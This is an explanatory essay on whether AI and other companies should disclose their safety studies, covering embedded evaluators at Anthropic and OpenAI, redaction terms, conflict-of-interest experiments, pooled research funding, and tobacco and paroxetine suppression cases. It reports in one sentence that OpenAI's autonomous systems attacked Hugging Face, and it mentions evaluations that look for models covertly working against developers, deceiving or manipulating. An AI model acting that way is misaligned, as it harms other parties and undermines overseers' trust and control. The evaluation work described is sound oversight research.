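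The public might also misread the results. Suppose Fernhill's chatbot has no effect on mood. With a standard error of 0.20, as in the earlier example, about one study in six would still show a fall in mood of 0.20 or more, and a newspaper could report it as proof of harm. An evaluator who had seen all the studies would be less likely to make that mistake. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models might automate research, after seeing non-public material. METR found that the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It judged this evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since. A hurried reader of the original report could have trusted the weak evidence, or noticed its flaws and wrongly concluded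 that the risk was high.

The worry about misreading would also count against the small, noisy studies that medical journals publish all the time. The usual remedy is to publish the criticism as well, as METR did. None of the three reasons applies strongly to Fernhill's unpublished studies of teenagers' mood. The studies would be of no use to an attacker, and the company could probably remove details of how the chatbot works without changing the results.

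### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

By August 2026 the public knew that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company should not edit evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days.

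The companies were asking for more control in private, according to a Reuters report of 13 October summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

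Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. Newer evaluators need Anthropic's approval for their reports until they know its models better, which is close to a veto. OpenAI, also speaking to Reuters, denied wanting the power to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details, and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

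Two days later Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, although METR can only publish and has no power to punish the company, as a bank regulator does.

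OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

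Confidentiality terms differ between assessors. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce faces a stricter limit. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

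The table compares these terms with those of a separate assessment of Anthropic that METR began in August and published in November.

| Evaluator | What the company may remove or delay | What the evaluator may still tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Information in preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; no veto | Whether it considers the redactions justified |
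| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether a finding depended heavily on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence; OpenAI may ask for a delay | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declines to confirm what employees said |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models; OpenAI may ask for a delay | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

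In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read staff's internal messages about their work. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

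The topics assessors examine matter as much as the access they get. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, so none of the four assessors is there to find out whether ChatGPT makes its users unhappy. If Fernhill copied the programme exactly, its three unpublished mood studies would remain undisclosed.

### What readers could learn from a redacted report

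METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much the public gains from this kind of disclosure. It examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI doing research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses free computing from them.

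METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

Readers still learned a good deal. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It also published one of the calculations behind the twofold estimate. On an index combining scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing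 the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptical reader could therefore use the published numbers to argue that METR's estimate was too high.

That reader could not examine the rest of the case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly what was missing, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain about them. It would help to have more people look at the evidence, but secrecy prevents that.

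Confidential access also allowed METR to catch a misleading public statement. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic said there that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July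 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. The timing alone does not show that METR's review prompted this.

A supporter of confidential disclosure can reasonably argue that this work exists only because Anthropic could redact it. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and would probably have shown it less if METR had insisted on publishing everything it saw. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them "if this is what it takes to get the report". He also thinks Congress should see the full version, by subpoena if necessary, which would give more people the evidence without making it public.

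Companies do not always redact heavily, either. Earlier in the year METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Companies probably redact more when the subject is more useful to their competitors.

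In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She says the science of losing control of AI is too immature for an evaluator to reach a trustworthy answer by checking a list of claims. Publishing the evidence would let other developers copy methods that work, since companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. It would also let scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate. Her last reason applies most directly to embedded evaluators. If they publish only conclusions, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, so Fernhill could hire the friendly one without parents ever knowing. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some evidence to protect intellectual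 property, so she and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much.

Secrets are also harder to keep once more people hold them. METR sorts confidential information into six levels and refers to unreleased models by codenames (METR, 2026), but it has still had two security incidents this year. In March attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The second attempt failed, and METR (2026) believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses. A regulator that collected every company's pathogen studies would be a much more attractive target.

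### Would companies stop looking?

People who want publication to remain voluntary argue instead that a duty to publish changes which studies a company runs. This argument applies to Fernhill's mood studies as well as to studies about pathogens.

Suppose Fernhill is considering a sixth study, a year-long test of whether heavy use of its chatbot worsens teenagers' mood. The study is worth $10 million to the company, after its costs, because it would help the designers improve the product. There is a 30% chance of a bad result, which would cost Fernhill $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers once it became public. If the law requires publication, the expected cost of a bad result is

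0.30 × $50 million = $15 million.

That is $5 million more than the study is worth, so Fernhill does not run it. If Fernhill could keep a bad result private, it would run the study and might quietly fix any problem it found. In this example, the duty to publish leaves the public with no study and perhaps a worse chatbot.

The duty to disclose most discourages the studies that are most needed. With the same costs, Fernhill would run the study only if it put the chance of a bad result below 20%. A company that was already fairly sure its product was safe would therefore keep testing it, but one with good reason to worry would stop.

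In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used an economic model to show that companies may investigate risks more when they can keep bad results private, and that this can leave society better off even though consumers learn less of what companies know. In their model, this advantage disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it was careless. In *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (2009), Matthias Dahm, Paula González and Nicolás Porteiro found in a model of drug research that full transparency deters some trials. Both papers show that the effect is possible but don't measure its size.

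Whether Fernhill would run the study depends on the figures assumed. A reassuring study is more believable if everyone knows the company would have had to publish a bad one. If that made a good result worth an extra $8 million, the 70% chance of getting one would add $5.6 million to the study's expected value, just enough for Fernhill to go ahead. Confidential disclosure could also make the study worth running. If a bad result cost only $20 million when it was disclosed confidentially to a regulator, the expected cost would fall to $6 million.

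Keeping publication voluntary does not remove the risk that companies will drop studies, because studies leak. Fernhill would drop its study if it thought a bad result had more than a two-thirds chance of leaking.

### How drug law avoids the problem

Drug law deals with much of this problem by requiring trials. In the United States, a company generally cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and approval depends on evidence from controlled trials. A company that avoids a trial for fear of the result gives up the chance to sell the drug. If approval would bring in $500 million, a 30% chance of an embarrassing failure is worth accepting.

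Nobody needs approval to release a general-purpose chatbot. Software sold to diagnose or treat an illness may need the FDA's permission, but Fernhill makes no medical claims, so it can skip the study and keep selling. Even for drugs, the approval requirement gives incomplete protection, because once a drug is on the market, its maker often decides whether to test it further, for example against a rival's product. Unless the FDA orders the trial, the maker then faces much the same choice as Fernhill.

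Lawmakers could require AI companies to run studies without requiring approval, as Casper and colleagues propose. In the example, any penalty above $5 million for failing to run the study would change Fernhill's decision. But someone would have to define an adequate study, or Fernhill could comply with a two-week survey too small to find anything. The state laws do not solve this, because a developer that feared having to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments could promise fewer of them in its framework.

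### Meta after the 2021 leaks

No law has yet required AI companies to publish their safety studies in full, so there is no direct evidence of how such a requirement would affect research. The closest case is Facebook, now Meta. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. The documents included research on Instagram and teenage girls.

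In a note to staff that he posted publicly in October 2021, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies attacked for studying their own effects learn that "it's safer not to look at all". He thought other companies had already drawn that conclusion, but said Facebook would continue its research.

The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that four current and former Meta employees had given documents to Congress. According to them, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's leak. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their communications, and that they describe findings more vaguely, avoiding words such as "illegal". Meta said the claims used a few examples to create a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved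 nearly 180 studies related to Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, on social issues including young people's safety and wellbeing.

Both accounts could be true. A company can approve many studies while steering researchers away from the questions most likely to embarrass it, and lawyers can make findings harder to obtain without reducing their number. If the employees are right, exposure made Meta more guarded about its research, which supports Zuckerberg's warning. But Meta was reacting to a leak, at a time when it had no general duty to publish its research, so leaving publication voluntary did not protect the research from the pressure that opponents of a mandate fear. A better test would compare how many sensitive studies Meta's researchers proposed, and how many the company rejected, before and after the leak.

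## The case that disclosure is too weak

If a law made Fernhill publish what it pays its two psychiatrists, they would still have the fees, the free computing and the chats, and any effect of these on their judgement would continue. Critics who make this point want to remove conflicts of interest, or at least to keep people who have them away from certain decisions. Some also argue that disclosure can make advice worse. Whether disclosure works matters because, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*, virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it.

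### The jar of coins

The best-known evidence against disclosure is an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore published in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the design and results in full.

The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds, from about three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value, which went to a randomly chosen estimator.

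Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and the estimators knew this. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimate was too high, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. One group of estimators working with these advisers saw a note about the conflict in large bold type below the adviser's suggestion. The other group learned nothing about the adviser's pay.

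| Average per jar (true value: $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

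Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers exceeded their private estimates by about $3.30 when their conflict was undisclosed and by about $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. Their estimates averaged $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 for estimators who did not know. The discount grew by $2.67 while the advice rose by $4.00, so the estimates were $1.33 higher.

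The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right because the advisers' exaggeration happened to offset a tendency to undervalue the jars, which even advisers with no conflict showed. On individual jars, the estimators were less accurate than without disclosure. The evidence that they earned less is a little weaker, since the fall in their earnings from $1.59 to $1.25 narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

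Cain and his co-authors proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers who expect people to discount their advice inflate it to compensate. For either reason, a psychiatrist who has just declared her fee from Fernhill might leave out a caveat she would otherwise have included.

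Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. Accurate answers improved the students' chances of winning $100. The suggestions still strongly affected their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

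The coin experiment gave estimators little information, so Cain, Loewenstein and Moore ran another with 261 people and four real houses near the university. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout and had a photograph, a map and a description of each house. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Those with no conflict suggested an average price of about $204,000. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 if it was undisclosed and $255,000 if it was disclosed. Later experiments in the same team's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) supported both explanations for the exaggeration.

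### Pressure to follow the advice

In six experiments reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure could also increase the pressure on people to follow advice, even while lowering their trust in it. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that she will receive a fee if he joins a trial. He may doubt her recommendation, but refusing would cost her the fee and seem to accuse her of dishonesty.

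The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. With a public register of payments, the disclosure doesn't come from the adviser, and people can usually consult it alone. Sah's results therefore count more against relying on doctors to declare their ties face to face than against a law that makes Fernhill publish them.

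### How far the experiments apply to research

Other experiments have given different results. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure affected neither the advisers nor the people they advised. Sah later found that disclosure could reduce bias where professional norms required advisers to put their clients first, as they do in medicine.

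Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the experiments with encouraging results are unrealistic. They say disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unnaturally clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in medicine is often unintentional. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the coin experiment, in which advisers knowingly wrote down numbers they did not believe.

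Advisers in the coin experiment also could not avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and found that those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A register might work in the same way if Fernhill's psychiatrist would rather give up her fee than see it on a public list. The American register of payments to doctors provides some field evidence of whether this happens.

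Published research differs from advice about a jar in several ways. An author cannot simply inflate a result, although she can choose what to measure. Reviewers and rivals may check her work, and her reputation suffers if they find it misleading. Her fee does not usually rise with each favourable result. Her readers can look at other papers, and they feel no social pressure to agree with someone they will never meet. The discounting problem seems more likely to carry over to research, since readers of a paper also have to guess how far a financial tie has shifted its conclusions.

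Two experiments tested how readers of research respond to disclosure. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the stated source of funding. The 269 doctors who replied were less willing to prescribe a drug if industry had paid for the trial, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) worked with a medical journal that received about 1,500 manuscripts during their trial. They showed the authors' declarations of interest to some reviewers but not others, and the two groups' ratings did not differ. These results suggest that readers may discount research too much, too little or discount the wrong studies. Neither experiment tested whether authors exaggerate more once they have declared a conflict of interest.

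### Recusal and refusal

*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* quotes Don Moore, a co-author of the coin experiment, as saying of conflicts of interest that policy should "look more at eliminating them and not just disclosing them". The mildest way to do this is recusal, in which people keep their ties but stay out of decisions that the ties might affect. US law, for example, forbids federal officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. Fernhill's psychiatrist could sit on a state panel on children's health and leave the room whenever it discussed chatbots. But recusal applies only to decisions, so it would not stop her from giving television interviews, though a producer could invite somebody else.

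Refusing to publish or accept industry-funded research is stricter than requiring disclosure. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, announced in 2013 that it would no longer publish research funded by the tobacco industry. The University of California considered banning tobacco money, but in 2007 it chose to review applications for it instead. Before a researcher applies, a committee of scientists considers whether the study is sound and could reach an objective conclusion, and the head of the campus then decides whether to allow the application.

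Reviewing study proposals may catch a study designed to find nothing, but it can't do much about a company's choice of researchers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice "industrial selection", and it could shape research even if every proposal passed review. Refusing company money would end that influence, but also any good research the money paid for.

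### The Health Effects Institute

Pooled funding is meant to let companies keep paying for research without choosing the researchers. Funders contribute to a shared fund, and people who do not answer to them decide who receives the money. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, founded in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry have typically each paid half of its core budget. The two often disagree about how strict pollution limits should be, and each would distrust research that the other paid for alone.

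HEI's sponsors can suggest topics, but they do not choose the projects. A research committee of independent scientists invites proposals, selects the teams and oversees their work. A review committee that had no part in choosing or overseeing the project then assesses the team's report and writes a commentary on it. HEI publishes both together, whether or not the findings suit the sponsors. If Fernhill's five mood studies had gone through such a system, parents would have all five, each with an expert's account of its weaknesses.

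The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which car makers helped to fund, faced a hard test in the late 1990s. Researchers at Harvard had followed people in six American cities and linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the data, but Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality. HEI arranged for a new team to reanalyse the data from both studies, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported tighter regulation of the car makers' products.

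Paying through an intermediary without such rules may be no better than paying researchers directly. American tobacco companies financed the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a board of scientific advisers, but industry lawyers selected some of its projects. HEI has weaknesses too, since its sponsors still influence which questions it studies and either side could stop paying.

### Who pays the evaluators of AI

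AI evaluators have the same problem as Fernhill's psychiatrists if the company they assess pays them. On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would test new models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Anthropic's announcement says that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and that the money should ideally come from a pool or from government, but neither source exists yet.

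The fee may matter less than its size suggests. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, well under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. A small nonprofit that depended on the same fee would have much more to lose by offending Anthropic. But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. According to Stanciuc, it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping other organisations adopt AI. A damning report on Claude could embarrass Accenture with its clients.

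On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and others published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories accept that a company may pay its evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. They also say that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company, a condition Accenture appears not to meet. Financial auditing has a similar rule. By 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, though those companies still pay for the audits.

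Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Apart from the free computing it uses, METR comes closer to this standard than Accenture does, because it relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of the leading AI companies.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Pooled funding would change neither the social ties nor Anthropic's control over access.

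An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid can matter a great deal. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this system for a random group of factories and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

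The researchers made these changes together, so the pool may not have caused most of the improvement. Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange for AI. Anyone with the right equipment can retest a chimney, but a second evaluator might reasonably disagree with the first about whether a model is safe.

### What the stronger remedies could cost

The usual reply to the critics is that cutting ties to companies would also cut researchers off from what only the companies can supply, most importantly data. HEI's scientists can measure the air without asking a car maker, but nobody can study how teenagers talk to Fernhill's chatbot unless Fernhill provides the chats. In 2018 a group of academics set up Social Science One, through which charitable foundations would pay for research on Facebook's data and Facebook would have no right to approve the papers. Although their funding was independent,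 the researchers still depended on Facebook for the data. Facebook delivered the main dataset long after they had expected it, and in 2021 it admitted that an error had left out about half of its American users.

In a more direct arrangement, Anthropic offers $5 million in grants for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. It promises researchers full independence, access to its models and technical support, and they will publish their work openly. The grants could produce good tests of what a chatbot says to someone in distress, but a study of what happens to real users over a year would also need those users' data. Unlike HEI's sponsors, Anthropic also runs the fund that selects the researchers.

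Expertise is also scarce. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that judging AI companies' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for those companies, so METR must compete with the companies for staff. A rule that excluded everyone with a past or present tie to an AI company could leave a panel of people who had never worked on a large model.

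Recusal can be narrower than that. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, lets specialists with conflicts of interest share what they know at its meetings, but not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the final judgement. Fernhill's psychiatrist could explain the chats to a panel on the same terms.

Anthropic says it pays Accenture because other funding is lacking, which is partly true. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and charitable donors created an AI Safety Fund for outside research, but it began with little more than $10 million. Anthropic now expects to spend about twenty times that every year on evaluation. If each large developer paid a similar amount into a single fund that assigned the evaluators, there would be plenty of money.

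AI companies would be harder to keep paying into a fund than car makers are to keep paying into HEI. An AI company that disliked the fund's first report could leave and hire a friendlier evaluator. Car makers probably have more reason to stay, because the EPA will regulate them with or without HEI's research. An AI fund might need a law requiring contributions, or a regulator that accepted only the fund's evaluations.

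## Do companies withhold unfavourable safety studies?

Proving that a company withheld a bad result requires knowing what its staff found, what it told the public, and why the two differed. Companies rarely volunteer this information. Outsiders have learned it from lawsuits, leaks and, for drugs, a regulator that kept its own list of trials.

### Tobacco

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the link between smoking and lung cancer to a 1939 paper and its confirmation to a 1950 article in a leading medical journal. In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette makers met to plan a response. They agreed that no company would gain an advantage by suggesting that its cigarettes were safer than the others, according to *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. A memo from their public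 relations firm ruled out any claim that a filter or a longer cigarette made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They said that they put people's health above every other business consideration, that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and that the subject needed more research. They kept to this "open question" position for more than forty years. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the industry's Tobacco Institute described the strategy in a memo to its president as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to the wiki SourceWatch.

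The tobacco companies' Council for Tobacco Research paid for some ordinary science, but the companies also used its "special projects" to seek favourable findings and expert witnesses for lawsuits. When secondhand smoke became an issue, the companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research. Internal documents showed that they feared their own studies of secondhand smoke would turn out badly and wanted research that looked independent.

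In private the manufacturers accepted that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. The research on cancer was public, so on that subject they mainly hid that they agreed with it. On other subjects they knew things that outsiders did not. By the early 1970s they had learned that people who smoke low-tar cigarettes take in more tar than advertised, because they puff more often, inhale more deeply and cover the ventilation holes with their fingers. For some time the companies understood this better than public health researchers did, and they went on promoting low-tar brands to smokers worried about their health.

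Philip Morris also tested sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most secondhand smoke. *Sidestream cigarette smoke effects on cardiovascular responses in conscious rats* describes extensive private tests at the company's secret laboratory in Germany, and reports that fresh sidestream smoke is two to six times as toxic, gram for gram, as the mainstream smoke a smoker inhales. In one experiment, quoted in *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society*, rats that had breathed mainstream smoke recovered by the next morning, while those that had breathed sidestream smoke still wheezed and rattled. A consultant discussed the results in a letter to Philip Morris's chief scientist. In public, the tobacco companies encouraged doubt that secondhand smoke was harmful.

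Outsiders took decades to learn this. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first published research on the tobacco industry's internal documents to 1995, 41 years after the Frank Statement. Legal settlements in 1998 forced the companies to make their lawsuit files public, although they still withhold some documents as privileged or as trade secrets, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts*.

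The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had run a scheme to deceive smokers. "They suppressed research, they destroyed documents," she wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She rejected the companies' argument that their promises of 1954 were sincere and that they had kept them. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling. Looking back in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), Kessler counted more than 4,000 findings of fact and described the evidence as "overwhelming".

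Kessler found that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept less dangerous cigarettes off the market. She ordered them to give the public access to the documents that had come out in court, but refused to make them publish all the information about health risks in their files. So even after finding fifty years of deception, she did not impose the kind of general duty to publish that some people now want for AI companies.

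### Paroxetine

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), compared its antidepressant paroxetine with an older drug and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents. In this trial, known as Study 329, neither drug did better than the placebo on the main measures chosen in advance. In a 1998 internal document, company staff wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that paroxetine had not been shown to work.

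A medical journal published the trial in 2001, and the authors concluded that paroxetine was effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft, with limited input from the named authors. The drug's manufacturer sent the paper to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved.

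In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of paroxetine in children and adolescents and published only one (CNN/Money, 2004). California Healthline's *New York Attorney General Files Suit Against GlaxoSmithKline* adds that the unpublished data allegedly showed that the drug worked no better than a placebo and might make suicidal thoughts more likely. Spitzer was the first to argue in a lawsuit that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

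GSK called the accusations "unfounded". It settled in August for $2.5 million, saying it wanted to avoid the cost of defending itself, according to American Medical News' *Drug firm settles New York lawsuit over Paxil data* (2004). So no court decided whether Spitzer was right. The law firm Reed Smith defended the company's conduct in its *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), pointing out that GSK had given the results of all its paediatric trials to the FDA and had presented the available negative ones at medical conferences.

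That defence is a fair reply to the charge that GSK hid the results from everyone. But a doctor who looked up paroxetine for a depressed fifteen-year-old in 2002 would have found the favourable paper, regardless of what the FDA had in its files.

Independent researchers later obtained the trial's data and published a new analysis in 2015. On a standard depression scale, patients' scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, according to MDedge. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five if neither of the drugs tested worked. The researchers also read the original case records of about a third of the patients and found that the company's team had recorded some suicidal behaviour under milder labels such as "mood lability", according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*. Nobody could have discovered this from the published paper or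 a summary of the results.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

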